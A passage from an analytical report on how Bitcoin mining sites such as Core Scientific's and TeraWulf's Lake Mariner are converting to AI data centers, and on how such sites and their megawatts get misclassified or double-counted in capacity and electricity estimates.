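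Most of the change seems to have come in 2026. The total rose from 243 MW in May to 485 MW in November. Marble and the first phase of Dalton were already complete in May, and Dalton's second phase isn't due until early 2027. If none of that second phase was billing yet, the extra 242 MW must have come from Denton and Muskogee. Muskogee had only 100 MW of gross power, so Denton must have added at least

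242 − 100 = 142 MW

in six months, or about half of its likely total.

Someone watching from outside would have seen the change in a different order. The substation and site boundaries could look the same throughout. Satellite photographs should first show bare ground where the company had cleared away mining buildings, then large halls with outdoor cooling equipment and probably rows of generators. Core Scientific estimates that large data centers typically take 18 to 24 months or longer from site selection to power, so these changes should be visible well before a tenant starts paying. Across the company's sites, about 150 MW was energized but not yet billed in March 2026, so a photograph of Denton from that month could have shown finished halls that CoreWeave was not yet using.

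Land records may be less helpful, because Core Scientific lists its Texas facilities as leased and a search for property in its name might miss Denton. The city's utility is a better place to look, because the supply agreement continues through the conversion.

### Mining while the builders work

Core Scientific kept mining at sites under conversion after it signed AI tenants, because it had existing power commitments to meet. It also had contracts to host other people's mining machines.

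A company that reserves 300 MW and leaves it unused for two years keeps that power from other customers. Core Scientific reports that more utilities now require minimum monthly payments, a minimum level of use or a fee for reserved capacity, partly to discourage this "power banking". A mining company can run its old machines to meet a minimum level of use while it builds.

This makes a site's electricity use a poor guide to the progress of its conversion. Suppose a site has to use at least 80 MW. At first, mining machines use all of it while crews build an AI hall next to them. A year later, the hall's first chips draw 40 MW and the owner turns off half the mining machines. After another six months, the chips draw 80 MW and mining has stopped. The monthly electricity bill shows 80 MW the whole time. Hourly records might show the load dropping less and less when power is expensive, but only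 if the miner was free to switch off.

At the end of 2025, Core Scientific's mining operations were still much larger than its AI hosting. The company had about 151,400 mining machines in operation, including machines it hosted for customers. At 3 to 3.5 kW each, they would draw 454 to 530 MW, about four times the 120 MW that CoreWeave was paying for. By then, Core Scientific was already describing its data centers as focused on AI and similar work.

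The accounts don't show how much of this mining the company did only to meet its power commitments. In the second quarter of 2026, its own machines earned $21.5 million and used $17.9 million of electricity, so they were still worth running if the company was paying for the staff and buildings anyway. After other running costs, mining lost about $2.3 million before depreciation. A company with no power commitments might have closed its worst sites sooner.

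### Hashrate, machines and electricity bills

A public mining company usually reports its hashrate, the total speed of its machines, in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. A falling hashrate is a reasonable sign that the company is removing machines, although it doesn't show what will replace them. Core Scientific's hashrate fell 11%, from 20.1 EH/s at the end of 2024 to 17.9 EH/s a year later, and its number of machines fell by a similar proportion.

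The number of mining machines Core Scientific owned fell from 164,000 to 135,500, but the number it hosted for customers more than doubled, from 7,100 to 15,900. An analyst who counted only the company's own machines would have overestimated how much mining had stopped.

The amount of bitcoin a company produces is a much worse sign of conversion. Core Scientific mined 65% less in 2025 than in 2024, partly because the bitcoin network halved the reward for each block in April 2024, as it does about every four years. More competition from other miners also reduced each machine's share. Even between the third quarters of the two years, both after the halving, production fell 55%, according to Core Scientific. Neither drop means that more than half of the machines had been removed to make room for AI.

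Core Scientific's spending on electricity is more informative, because it reports AI hosting and mining separately:

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI power billed at the end of the quarter | 120 MW | 225 MW | 395 MW |
| Electricity for AI hosting | $6.3 million | $21.1 million | $35.1 million |
| Electricity for mining, including hosted machines | $31.3 million | $30.6 million | $20.2 million |
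| AI hosting's share of revenue | 39% | 67% | 83% |

The electricity bill for CoreWeave, the AI tenant, overtook the bill for mining in the second quarter of 2026. Electricity prices differ between sites, so the dollar amounts don't convert exactly into megawatts, but price differences are unlikely to explain such a large change. Tenants may pay for space they don't use, but CoreWeave's electricity costs rose by 67% between the first and second quarters, so it was clearly running many more computers.

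Core Scientific's revenue shifted to AI hosting before its electricity spending did, so dating the conversion by revenue puts it too early. In the first quarter of 2026, AI hosting brought in two-thirds of the company's revenue but accounted for only 41% of its spending on electricity. Billed AI power almost doubled that quarter, yet spending on electricity for mining barely fell. Most of the new AI load had been added to the mining load and had not yet replaced it.

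By the third quarter, AI hosting had reached 92% of revenue, and Core Scientific's own mining brought in $12.3 million, down from $57.4 million a year earlier. Ehsan reports that about 100 MW for CoreWeave was in testing in November, on top of the 485 MW already billed. That would bring CoreWeave close to its full 590 MW.

If Core Scientific stops mining by the end of December, some of its sites may have no computers running for a while. AMD's leases start in 2027, and new halls usually fill in stages. An analyst should take such a site off the list of mines in January, but shouldn't add it to the list of working AI data centers until there is evidence that a tenant has moved in.

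## Crusoe, TeraWulf and other routes from mining to AI

Core Scientific mostly replaces mining halls with AI halls. Other mining companies have entered the AI business in different ways, some without converting a mine. For counting AI sites, a company's history matters less than whether each site's owner sold the mine, built beside it, replaced it, or has only announced a plan. The evidence in these cases mainly helps distinguish AI from mining. A named tenant often helps distinguish AI from cloud computing too, but not training from inference.

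### Crusoe sold its mines and built elsewhere

Oil wells often bring up natural gas along with the oil, and operators commonly burn it off, or flare it, when no pipeline is nearby. Crusoe began in 2018 by putting containers of computers beside such wells, generating electricity from the gas and using it to mine bitcoin. By March 2025 it had deployed more than 425 of these small data centers in seven states, totaling more than 250 MW, according to DCD's *Crusoe exits crypto operations to focus on AI sell business to NYDIG*. They average about 0.6 MW each, enough for at most about 460 H100s.

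Crusoe started renting out AI chips in 2022. Contrary Research reports that this service, Crusoe Cloud, began with a small number of chips in a remote Montana data center and soon expanded to Virginia and Texas. Cryptocurrency remained the larger business for some time. It had historically brought in nearly all of Crusoe's revenue, according to a May 2024 article on the company's website (Crusoe, 2024).

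The best evidence that any of Crusoe's mines became AI sites comes from the company's report on its 2023 environmental record. According to the summary of that report in DCD's *Crusoe pivots to building data centers plans 100MW facility*, flare sites powered around a third of Crusoe Cloud, and the rest ran in other companies' data centers. So Crusoe ran AI chips at oil fields, but it could have put them in new containers beside its mining containers, or at wells where it had never mined. A site counts as converted only if Crusoe replaced the mining machines in a container with AI chips, and neither its announcements nor the press coverage identifies a site where it did.

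On March 25, 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that NYDIG, a bitcoin and power company, planned to buy its whole mining operation, including the flare-gas business. About 135 employees were to move to NYDIG and keep running it. *NYDIG acquisition of Crusoe Energy's bitcoin mining operations*, a notice from NYDIG's law firm, Davis Polk, lists over 270 MW of generating equipment in the deal. DCD reported that week that Crusoe "has sold" the operation, although the deal still needed regulatory approval. Because the mines were to keep operating under NYDIG, an analyst who removed them from a list of mines when Crusoe moved to AI would have been wrong.

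Crusoe became well known for its AI capacity in Abilene, Texas, on the campus that OpenAI and Oracle use. DCD's *Crusoe confirms plans for 200MW AI data center in Texas* describes an early plan for a site with up to 100,000 AI chips. Crusoe announced an expansion to 1.2 GW on March 18, 2025, a week before it announced the sale of its mines. Epoch AI estimates 147 MW per building, so 1.2 GW is about eight buildings, each using as much power as 250 of Crusoe's average oil-field containers.

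Epoch AI's satellite images of Abilene begin with workers clearing land, followed by new buildings and roofs, so Crusoe didn't refit mining halls there. The documents indicate that Crusoe ran some AI chips at oil fields, agreed to sell its mines, and built its large AI halls from scratch, although it is often named among the companies that converted mines to AI.

### AI buildings beside the mine at Lake Mariner

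TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus is at a former coal plant in Barker, New York, on Lake Ontario. On September 30, 2025, TeraWulf had 245 MW of mining capacity there and 22.5 MW for AI and similar work. The 22.5 MW is probably total facility power, since the AI buildings then in service had 18 MW of IT power, which would imply a PUE of about 1.25.

In February 2026 TeraWulf (2026) listed six AI buildings with a combined 438 MW of IT power. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, rents 60 MW of it. Fluidstack, a company that runs AI computing for others, rents the rest, and Google has agreed to back its lease payments. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) lists Anthropic as the likely user of Fluidstack's buildings and estimates that they hold Google's AI chips (TPUs). Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* (2026) infers that Core42 uses Nvidia B200s.

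| Building | IT power | Tenant | In satellite images | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WULF Den | 2 MW | Core42 | Too small to follow | Operating by September 2025 |
| CB1 | 16 MW | Core42 | Land clearing from October 2024 | Operating by October 2025 |
| CB2 | 42 MW | Core42 | Complete on March 2, 2026 | Earning rent since March 2026 |
| CB3 | 42 MW | Fluidstack | Land clearing from June 2025, shell complete by March 2, 2026 | Earning rent in full since July 2026 |
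| CB4 | 168 MW | Fluidstack | Shell unfinished in March 2026, mostly complete in July | Two of four halls energized in early November 2026 |
| CB5 | 168 MW | Fluidstack | Foundations in March 2026, shell complete in July | Due by the end of March 2027 |

Dry coolers release the heat outdoors, according to Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026), an earlier entry covering both tenants. The indoor equipment is probably liquid-cooled. Data Center Richness' *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project* reports that Schneider Electric and its subsidiary Motivair, which specializes in liquid cooling, delivered more than $290 million of equipment to the campus.

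Dated images work well here because each AI building is new and stands apart from the mine, but coolers can appear months before a building is in use. On March 2, 2026, CB4 already had 17 cooling units on its roof, although the builders hadn't finished its shell. Converting those coolers into megawatts would have counted CB4 about eight months before its first computers came on. In July, the row of backup generators on CB4's east side was still incomplete, and CB5 had no generators yet. At this campus, at least, generators went in after the coolers, so they are a better sign that a building is nearly ready.

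### Moving fans and paid rent

Evidence from outside a building can differ greatly from evidence in the landlord's accounts, as a drone video from May 8, 2026, shows. Epoch AI saw several of CB3's cooling units running in the video and concluded that the building was probably in full operation around that date. The fans at CB2 were still, which suggested to Epoch AI that nobody was using that building.

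The accounts show nearly the reverse. The building with still fans had a paying tenant, and the one with moving fans was probably still in testing. On the day of the video, TeraWulf (2026) reported that it had been earning rent on all 60 MW of Core42's space since the end of March and that CB3 was nearing completion. By June 30 it was operating 81 MW, which fits Core42's 60 MW plus half of CB3. It delivered the rest of CB3 in early July (TeraWulf, 2026).

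Both kinds of evidence can be correct. Core42 may have been paying for space before it had computers to put there, or its computers may have been idle that day. Cold weather is another possible explanation, because dry coolers then need less air from their fans. A single video can't show which explanation is true, but it is a good reason not to treat moving fans as proof of a finished building.

Epoch AI has a mixed record on the campus's schedule. In February, TeraWulf expected to energize CB5 in the fourth quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thought this optimistic, judging by the pace of work on CB4 and by other projects such as Abilene, and added three months. By November, TeraWulf also expected to finish CB5 by the end of March 2027 (Griffin 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). But Epoch AI's forecast for CB4 was too early. It expected the whole building to be operating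 by October 31, but at the time of the earnings call only two of the four halls had power, and the tenant hadn't started paying for them.

Chip counts are much less certain than megawatts. In July 2026 Epoch AI projected that the finished campus would have 1,046,000 H100-equivalents on 436 MW of IT power (it leaves out the small WULF Den). Its newer entries divide the same 436 MW between the two tenants and project 527,000 for Fluidstack's buildings and 72,000 for Core42's:

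527,000 + 72,000 = 599,000 H100-equivalents

That is 43% lower, though the buildings and their power did not change. Epoch AI probably revised its assumptions about the chips that CB4 and CB5 will hold.

### How much mining is left at Lake Mariner

TeraWulf is reusing parts of the mine for AI as well as building beside it. It has said so in several quarterly reports, without giving the number of megawatts or naming the halls. It also wrote down $25.7 million of property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, which could reflect either giving up mining halls or a fall in the value of mining machines.

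Its mining revenue allows a rough estimate. TeraWulf earned $43.4 million from mining in the third quarter of 2025 and about $13.2 million a year later. Part of the drop is due to the price of bitcoin. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the average price of the bitcoin mined by MARA, a larger company, fell 37% over the same year. If TeraWulf received similar prices, the amount it mined in the third quarter of 2026 was

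$13.2 million ÷ ($43.4 million × 0.63) ≈ 48%

of the amount a year earlier. If the mine's power fell in proportion from 245 MW, it was still drawing almost 120 MW, more than the 102 MW that AI tenants were paying for. This estimate could easily be off by a third, because it ignores changes in competition and in the efficiency of the machines. But the mine was clearly still a large part of the site's load in a quarter when AI hosting made up 83% of the company's revenue.

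Revenue is also a poor measure of the size of the AI side. TeraWulf's income from AI leases nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $31.9 million to $63 million. Its paying capacity rose from 60 MW at the start of April to 102 MW in July, which isn't enough to explain the increase. TeraWulf expects leases to bring in about $700 million a year once CB5 is finished and all 438 MW are earning rent:

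$700 million ÷ 438 MW ≈ $1.6 million per megawatt per year

At that rate, 102 MW should earn about $41 million a quarter. The other $22 million presumably came from something besides ordinary rent, such as payments for extra construction the tenants requested. An analyst who divided the full $63 million by the ordinary rent per megawatt would have estimated TeraWulf's working AI capacity at nearly 160 MW.

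Construction cost is a clearer sign of what kind of building TeraWulf is putting up. The company expects to spend about $8.9 million per megawatt of IT power, excluding the tenants' chips, which is about 18 times the cost of the cheapest mines.

### Refitting and replacing mining halls

Some owners convert the mine itself. Riot Platforms has converted part of its 700 MW Rockdale mine in Texas to AI hosting. It reported its first data center revenue, $33.2 million, for the first quarter of 2026. Most of it came from a deal with AMD, which has also signed leases with Core Scientific, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s $21 million HPC revenue surpasses bitcoin mining for first time*.

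A landlord that refits a hall may bill the tenant for the work as well as the rent, so Riot's $33.2 million doesn't necessarily mean it had more AI capacity than TeraWulf, which earned $21 million from its AI leases in the same quarter. At TeraWulf's expected rent, $33.2 million would correspond to about 83 MW, but the true capacity could be much smaller if some of that money was for refitting. Even 83 MW would take up only a small part of Rockdale, and most of the site could still be a mine.

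Bitfarms, a Quebec company, decided to demolish its mines. Tully (2026), in *Meet ‘Captain Keel,’ the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, traces the plan to late 2023, when Ben Gagnon, then the company's chief mining officer, concluded that its power supplies were worth more than its mining machines. He proposed to stop mining, sell the machines and supply the electricity to new plants built where the mines had stood. At first he considered industrial users in general. Core Scientific's agreement in early 2024 to rebuild its Austin site for CoreWeave convinced him that AI companies were the right customers, and he became chief executive that July.

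On April 1, 2026, Bitfarms renamed itself Keel Infrastructure and moved its legal home from Canada to the United States. Its sites stretch from Quebec to Washington state. Because of the change, someone comparing an old list of Canadian mining companies with a new list of American data center companies could count the same sites twice or lose track of them.

Tully wrongly says Bitfarms' mines are full of GPUs, the kind of chip used for AI. If they were, the company could have switched to AI by changing its software, and Gagnon would have had no reason to sell the machines.

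### Plans without working AI capacity

An announcement can describe anything from an informal understanding to a building that is nearly finished. HIVE, a Canadian miner, has only a nonbinding letter of intent for its site in Boden, Sweden. Hyperscale Data has gone further in Michigan, where it has stopped mining to make way for an AI customer, but the site won't be a working AI data center until that customer's computers are running.

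The plan for TeraWulf's Justified campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, is better documented. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic signed a 20-year lease there, worth roughly $19 billion, for about 401 MW of IT power. The site has up to about 480 MW of gross power, a working substation and more than 250 acres to build on. Griffin reports that in November the builders were putting in foundation piles, the engineering drawings were about 90% complete, and TeraWulf had signed a contract with the construction company Fluor for all three buildings.

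That is strong evidence that TeraWulf intends to finish Justified, but the campus has no AI computing yet. In August TeraWulf expected to deliver the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and the last in early 2028. By November it expected to start in late 2027 and finish in the second quarter of 2028. Google has promised support if Anthropic defaults after the lease begins, which makes the project easier to finance but doesn't speed up construction.

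TeraWulf bought Justified as a former industrial site with a grid connection, so it isn't a converted Bitcoin mine either. The company is looking for more sites like it. Another Kentucky site, Muskie, has contracts for up to 1 GW of electricity. The first 500 MW should begin to arrive in 2028. The second 500 MW depends on a new gas plant that TeraWulf expects around 2031, though it hopes to get some of that power by 2029. TeraWulf's planned Maryland campus is at an existing power station.

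Adding these sites together gives very large totals. In February 2026 TeraWulf described a portfolio of about 2.9 GW of gross power across five sites, including purchases it had not yet completed. It had 39 MW of IT power online for AI at the time:

2,900 ÷ 39 ≈ 74

At any plausible PUE, the distinction between gross and IT power explains at most a small part of that difference. Almost all of the 2.9 GW consisted of land, contracts and Bitcoin mines.

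### How widespread the change was in late 2026

By November 2026 most large miners were relying on AI leases for growth, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026). Some had also changed how they described themselves. CleanSpark (2026), which had signed a $6.6 billion AI lease, called itself a "data center developer" to investors. Cipher Digital reported its first revenue from AI and similar leases in the third quarter and extended its lease at a site called Barber Lake, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026).

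Outside companies are also buying into mining companies. AiOnX, a data center developer, agreed to pay $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets, according to *Cracks in the crypto world?* (Amir, 2026). AiOnX plans to convert Genesis's sites into AI data centers for large cloud companies. The deal shows that AiOnX considers the sites valuable, but buying a stake doesn't by itself remove any mining machines.

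Miners are rushing into AI partly because mining is doing poorly. Bitcoin fell to about $55,000 just before Thanksgiving, and hashprice dropped to its lowest level in at least a year. Several miners, including MARA, Riot and CleanSpark, have sold bitcoin to cover costs, pay down debt or fund construction. Low hashprice also makes the shift to AI look further along than it is, because a miner may switch off old machines that lose money without having an AI tenant lined up.

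The shift from mining to AI is still modest when measured by working AI capacity rather than signed leases. Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW in November and TeraWulf for 102 MW. Their combined 587 MW is about 6% of the 10,275 MW that EIA found at 101 American mines in early 2024. The comparison is loose because it leaves out other companies' AI capacity, sets IT power against the mines' total power, and includes buildings on land that was never used for mining. But it suggests that companies have announced much more AI capacity than they have built.

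MARA is part of the shift from mining to AI but is still mostly a miner. It produced 24.4 bitcoin a day in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than a year earlier. The bitcoin network issues about 450 new coins a day, so MARA earned more than 5% of them. It is working on two data center leases, but its managers acknowledge that the leases could slip into 2027.

A few public companies still focus mainly on mining. PRISM MarketView names American Bitcoin and BitFuFu, and notes that American Bitcoin's latest results include no plan for AI.

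## How sites and megawatts get misclassified

Mining companies often change their names and investor presentations well before they change the machines in all their buildings, so anyone adding up AI capacity can put a site in the wrong category, or in the right category with the wrong number of megawatts. If someone counts a whole campus as AI when half of it is a mine, and also treats total power as IT power at a PUE of 1.3, the errors multiply and the estimate is 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times the correct figure.

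### Mines counted as AI, and AI counted as something else

A working mine can end up on a list of AI sites if someone mistakes its owner's plans for what is already there. In the clearest documented case, Tully mistakenly described Bitfarms' mines as full of GPUs. SatVu called the Rockdale mine a "data centre", which is a milder case because many people use that term for mines too. None of the AI trackers appears to have knowingly listed a working mine, though Xie and colleagues don't discuss mines in their main text.

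An old list of mines can cause the opposite error. EIA's count of 137 American mines dates from February 2024 and still includes any that have since become AI sites. An analyst who used it today to remove mines from a set of candidates would also remove the AI halls at those sites. No published estimate seems to have made this mistake, but it will become easier to make as more of these halls open.

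AI halls listed as cloud data centers are harder to document, because anyone who could prove the error would normally correct the list. Comparing two estimates for 2024 gives an idea of the scale. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), a report from the International Energy Agency, puts the electricity use of the world's data centers at 415 TWh. It attributes 15% of that to accelerated servers, which contain GPUs or similar chips:

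415 TWh × 0.15 ≈ 62 TWh

That figure appears to leave out cooling, since the IEA attributes 24% of server electricity to accelerated servers and about 60% of total data center electricity to servers. Adding 30% for cooling and other overhead would bring it to about 81 TWh. Xie and colleagues estimated 57.2 TWh for AI-oriented sites in the same year, including overhead. We would expect a gap like this, about 24 TWh, if a lot of AI hardware were in buildings that nobody had identified as AI sites. Some of the gap has other causes, because accelerated servers also do scientific and graphics work. The IEA itself treats them as a second-best measure of AI.

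### A mixed campus with one label

Many databases have a single field for a site's type, so they mislabel part of any mixed campus. Aterio labels each site by its main use, and Xie and colleagues can count an entire cloud campus as AI because it has one AI hall. Epoch AI avoids part of the problem by counting only the AI chips it estimates are at a site. Nobody has published the actual split between AI and other uses for a mislabeled campus, so the size of the error is unknown.

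An invented example shows how large the error could be. A former mine has 300 MW of gross power. One AI building is running, with 60 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.25, so it needs 75 MW in total. Mining machines still use 150 MW. A tenant has leased a second AI building, with 100 MW of IT power, that is still under construction. The table applies four rules to this site, assuming 1.275 kW of IT power per H100, as in Pilz and Heim's server estimate.

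| Rule (invented example) | AI capacity recorded | H100s implied |
|---|---|---|
| The owner calls itself an AI company, so count the whole site | 300 MW | 235,000 |
| Count all the IT power that AI tenants have leased | 160 MW | 125,000 |
| Label the site by its largest use, which is mining | 0 MW | 0 |
| Count the IT power of AI buildings that are running | 60 MW | 47,000 |

The last rule gives the right answer for working capacity. The lease rule is reasonable for a forecast, as long as the total is presented as one. Counting the whole site gives five times the true figure. Dividing the 300 MW by the PUE would only reduce this to four times, because most of the error comes from misclassifying the site's capacity.

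Labeling a site by its largest use also exaggerates the change when the second building opens. The AI buildings then need 200 MW, leaving at most 100 MW for mining, so the label changes from mine to AI. A database that assigns the site's full power to its label records a jump in AI power from 0 to 300 MW, when the real increase is from 60 to 160 MW. Across many sites at different stages of conversion, some of these errors would cancel out. The errors from counting whole sites wouldn't, because they all make the total too high.

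### Gross power read as IT power

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that data centers use only about 50% of their interconnection capacity on average, but warn that this figure is poorly documented. Interconnection capacity is similar to gross power, except that it is the amount the developer has requested from the grid.

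Epoch AI estimates that AI sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average, but capacity here means the power the facility can use, not the size of its grid connection. This estimate and the one above can both be right if the connection is 1.2 to 1.6 times as large as the facility's capacity. That is plausible because data centers often request oversized connections at first and fill up gradually, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

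Gross and leasable power can differ widely at former mines: Core Scientific has 1,426 MW of gross power but 920 MW of leasable power. No published AI total is clearly based on a miner's gross power, but an analyst who has only the gross figure could easily count all of it as AI capacity.

An analyst can also confuse IT power with the power of the chips alone. Epoch AI divides a site's power into four nested amounts: the GPUs, the servers that contain them, all IT equipment, and the whole facility. When it doesn't have detailed specifications for a server, Epoch AI assumes that a site needs 1.74 watts of IT power for every watt of rated chip power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, dividing total facility power by a chip's rating would overstate the number of chips by a factor of

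1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 2.4

The same confusion can make estimates too low. If a landlord reports 100 MW of IT power and an analyst assumes the figure includes cooling, the analyst will divide by 1.4 and estimate only 71 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause even larger errors, as with the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site.

### One site, several companies

A large AI site may have a landlord, a company that owns the chips and another that uses them, and each may announce the same megawatts. Epoch AI lists 824 MW of IT power at the Abilene campus, with Oracle as the owner and OpenAI in the site's name. Crusoe, which builds the campus, also includes it in its own announcements. Someone who added up the three companies' capacity would get

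3 × 824 = 2,472 MW

from one group of buildings. Lake Mariner could produce the same error, with TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Anthropic.

Totals compiled from company announcements are the most likely to count a site more than once, though there doesn't seem to be a documented case of a published world total that counted one three times. Coordinates are more useful than names for finding duplicates, because one database might name a site after its town and another after its tenant. The boundaries of a site can also differ. Epoch AI may list either a single building or a whole campus as one data center, and it generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart if they share an owner or operator. An analyst still has to check whether two entries at the same place are duplicates or separate halls, because deleting a real second hall would make the total too low.

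### "High-performance computing" and training

High-performance computing (HPC) originally meant scientific work on supercomputers, such as weather forecasting. Mining companies now often use it for the part of their business that rents space to AI tenants. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, uses the term "AI/HPC operations" in its account of former miners. The term is convenient for describing what these companies sell, but it doesn't specify whether a particular tenant trains models, serves users or runs simulations.

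The Uptime Institute also reports that these new facilities are "concurrently maintainable", meaning staff can service any part of the power or cooling system without switching off the computers. Like backup power, this matters more to a tenant who serves users than to one who only trains models. There is no clear documented case of someone wrongly taking "HPC" at a former mine to mean AI training, probably because tenants rarely disclose what they run.

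The IEA notes that colocation operators often have little information about the work done in their buildings. Researchers also lack this information. Golden and colleagues describe training dates and locations as "generally unobserved" and obtained verified training information for only four models. They linked each model to its developer's data centers, which is a sensible way to estimate an average effect, but it would be a mistake to count all of those data centers as training capacity. A large campus that Epoch AI counts as one data center may also not be a single training cluster, because Epoch AI groups buildings whether or not a network connects them.

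Assuming that all AI capacity is for training has a less obvious effect on estimates that start from electricity use. For 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80% of their computing capability for training and 20% for inference, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If power rises in a straight line between idle and full use, the averages are

training: 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 84% of rated power

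inference: 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 36% of rated power

An average draw of 100 MW would then correspond to servers rated at 119 MW if they were all training, but 278 MW if they were all doing inference. An analyst who mistook inference for training would miss more than half of the servers. The real difference may be smaller, because utilization is poorly documented. When Smith and colleagues raised both inference utilization and idle power to 30%, their projection for all American data centers in 2030 rose by 21%, with no change in the number of servers.

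### How official statistics treat mining

Official statistics differ on whether data center electricity use includes cryptocurrency mining, and the IEA has not been consistent. In January 2024 it estimated that data centers, AI and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 TWh in 2022, according to a passage quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). But the IEA's own summary of the report, *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, mentions all three in one sentence and then attributes the 460 TWh to data centers. In the trade press, Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* also reports the 460 TWh as data center use, without separating out mining.

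This is the best-documented error of its kind, and its size is known. Mining accounted for 110 TWh of the total, according to S&P Global (2024), which leaves

460 − 110 = 350 TWh

for everything else. Treating the full 460 TWh as ordinary data centers therefore overstates their use by 31%. Anyone who then multiplied it by AI's share of data center electricity would overstate AI's consumption by the same percentage.

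By July 2024 the IEA was giving a separate figure for data centers without cryptocurrencies, 1–1.3% of the world's electricity demand in 2022, according to Jones (2024), *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA*. The combined figure had been almost 2%. The 415 TWh estimate for 2024 also seems to leave mining out. The IEA divides data centers into enterprise, colocation and hyperscale sites, with no category for mines, and estimates that their electricity use grew by 12% a year. Working backward from 415 TWh at that rate gives about 331 TWh in 2022, much closer to 350 than to 460. Comparing 460 TWh for 2022 with 415 TWh for 2024 without noticing the change would suggest that data centers' electricity use fell by 10%, although it was growing quickly.

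In the United States, Smith and colleagues exclude mining, as their laboratory did in its 2024 report. The Congressional Research Service (2026) repeats the laboratory's earlier estimate that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity, and notes that this leaves out cryptocurrency. Utility Dive reports that EIA's preliminary range for mining was 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity, or roughly 24 to 92 TWh. Including mines would therefore have raised the data center figure by roughly 14% to 52%.

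EIA has studied mines and data centers separately. Utility Dive reports that the agency agreed to destroy the data from its withdrawn 2024 survey of miners, so that survey leaves no official record to compare with the same sites after conversion. For its 2026 pilots, EIA defines a data center as a building, or a delineated part of one, that mainly houses computer servers and related equipment. The agency's letter to Senator Warren doesn't mention mining, and it is unclear whether a mining machine counts as a server. In a Reuters report on the pilots, Kearney calls mines "a different type of data center".

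EIA's definition would let a company report an AI hall separately from the mine next to it. But the pilots won't produce a complete count, because EIA asks each company about at least one data center in the region, not all of them. The results also won't be official statistics.

| Estimate | Covers | Electricity | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, January 2024 | World, 2022 | 460 TWh | Included |
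| IEA, April 2025 | World, 2024 | 415 TWh | Apparently excluded |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | United States, 2024 | 192 TWh | Excluded |
| EIA pilots, 2026 | Selected areas | No total | Unclear |

Whether an electricity total includes mining matters when a mine converts to AI. Suppose a site draws 80 MW all year, or about 0.7 TWh, both before and after the conversion. The load on the grid stays the same, and so does a combined total like the IEA's 460 TWh. But a data center total that excludes mining rises by 0.7 TWh, which can look like new demand on the grid.

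This effect could be noticeable nationally. Smith and colleagues project that American data centers will use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. If every mine in EIA's range became an AI data center that used the same amount of electricity, 24 to 92 TWh of that growth, or 5% to 20%, would be electricity the grid was already supplying. The true share will probably be lower because some owners will keep mining or close their sites.

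Smith and colleagues estimate from shipments of servers and chips, so they don't need to know which sites have converted to AI. They count an AI server wherever its owner installs it. This avoids most labeling errors but introduces a geographic one. For custom AI chips such as Google's, their data supplier uses the worldwide total as the American total, although Google also offers its chips in other places, including the Netherlands and Taiwan.

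### What backup generators prove

Even good evidence about a site can mislead an analyst who ignores how common mines are among the candidates. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows by how much. In this invented example, every candidate is either a mine or a data center. Rows of backup generators stand at 90% of the data centers and 5% of the mines. For a site with generators,

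chance of a mine = (share of mines × 5%) ÷ (share of mines × 5% + share of data centers × 90%)

If an analyst has 1,000 candidate sites, half of them mines and half data centers, then 25 mines and 450 data centers have generators. The chance that a site with generators is a mine is 25 ÷ 475, or about 5%. If the analyst instead started from a list of mining companies' properties, and 900 of the 1,000 sites are mines, then at the same rates 45 mines and 90 data centers have generators, and the chance is 45 ÷ 135, or 33%.

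| Mines among the candidates (invented example) | Chance of a mine if there are generators | Chance of a mine if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 90% | 33% | 99% |

So the same generators are nearly conclusive evidence in a general search for large data centers but leave a lot of doubt in a search of mining companies' land, which is the search someone tracking conversions would do. A half-converted mine may also have generators for an AI hall that isn't running yet. If 20% of the mines had generators instead of 5%, the chance in the last row would rise from 33% to 67%.

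Generators are much less useful for telling AI sites from cloud sites. In the case where half the candidates are mines, suppose the data centers are split evenly between AI and cloud, and 80% of the AI sites and all of the cloud sites have generators, which keeps the data center average at 90%. A site with generators then has a 42% chance of being for AI, up from 25%, but its chance of being for cloud rises even more, from 25% to 53%. AI becomes more likely only because the generators make a mine less likely.

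A real search would have more categories. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and some factories also draw steady power around the clock, and some of these have generators too. A second clue, such as a permit for high-capacity cooling, can help a lot if it is independent of the first. Two news articles based on the same press release are not independent, so an analyst should count them as one piece of evidence.

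### Checks for each error

| Error | Effect on estimates of AI computing power | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mine counted as AI after an announcement | Too high | Look for installed chips or a tenant that has started using power |
| AI hall still listed as a mine | Too low | Compare the date of the list with newer photographs, leases and company accounts |
| AI hall listed as cloud | Too low | Look for dense racks and liquid cooling; compare the total with chip sales |
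| One label for a mixed campus | Too high or too low | Classify each building separately |
| Gross power read as IT power | Too high | Find the definition, subtract mining and unused power, then divide by the PUE |
| Same megawatts counted for several companies | Too high | Match sites by coordinates and count each building once |
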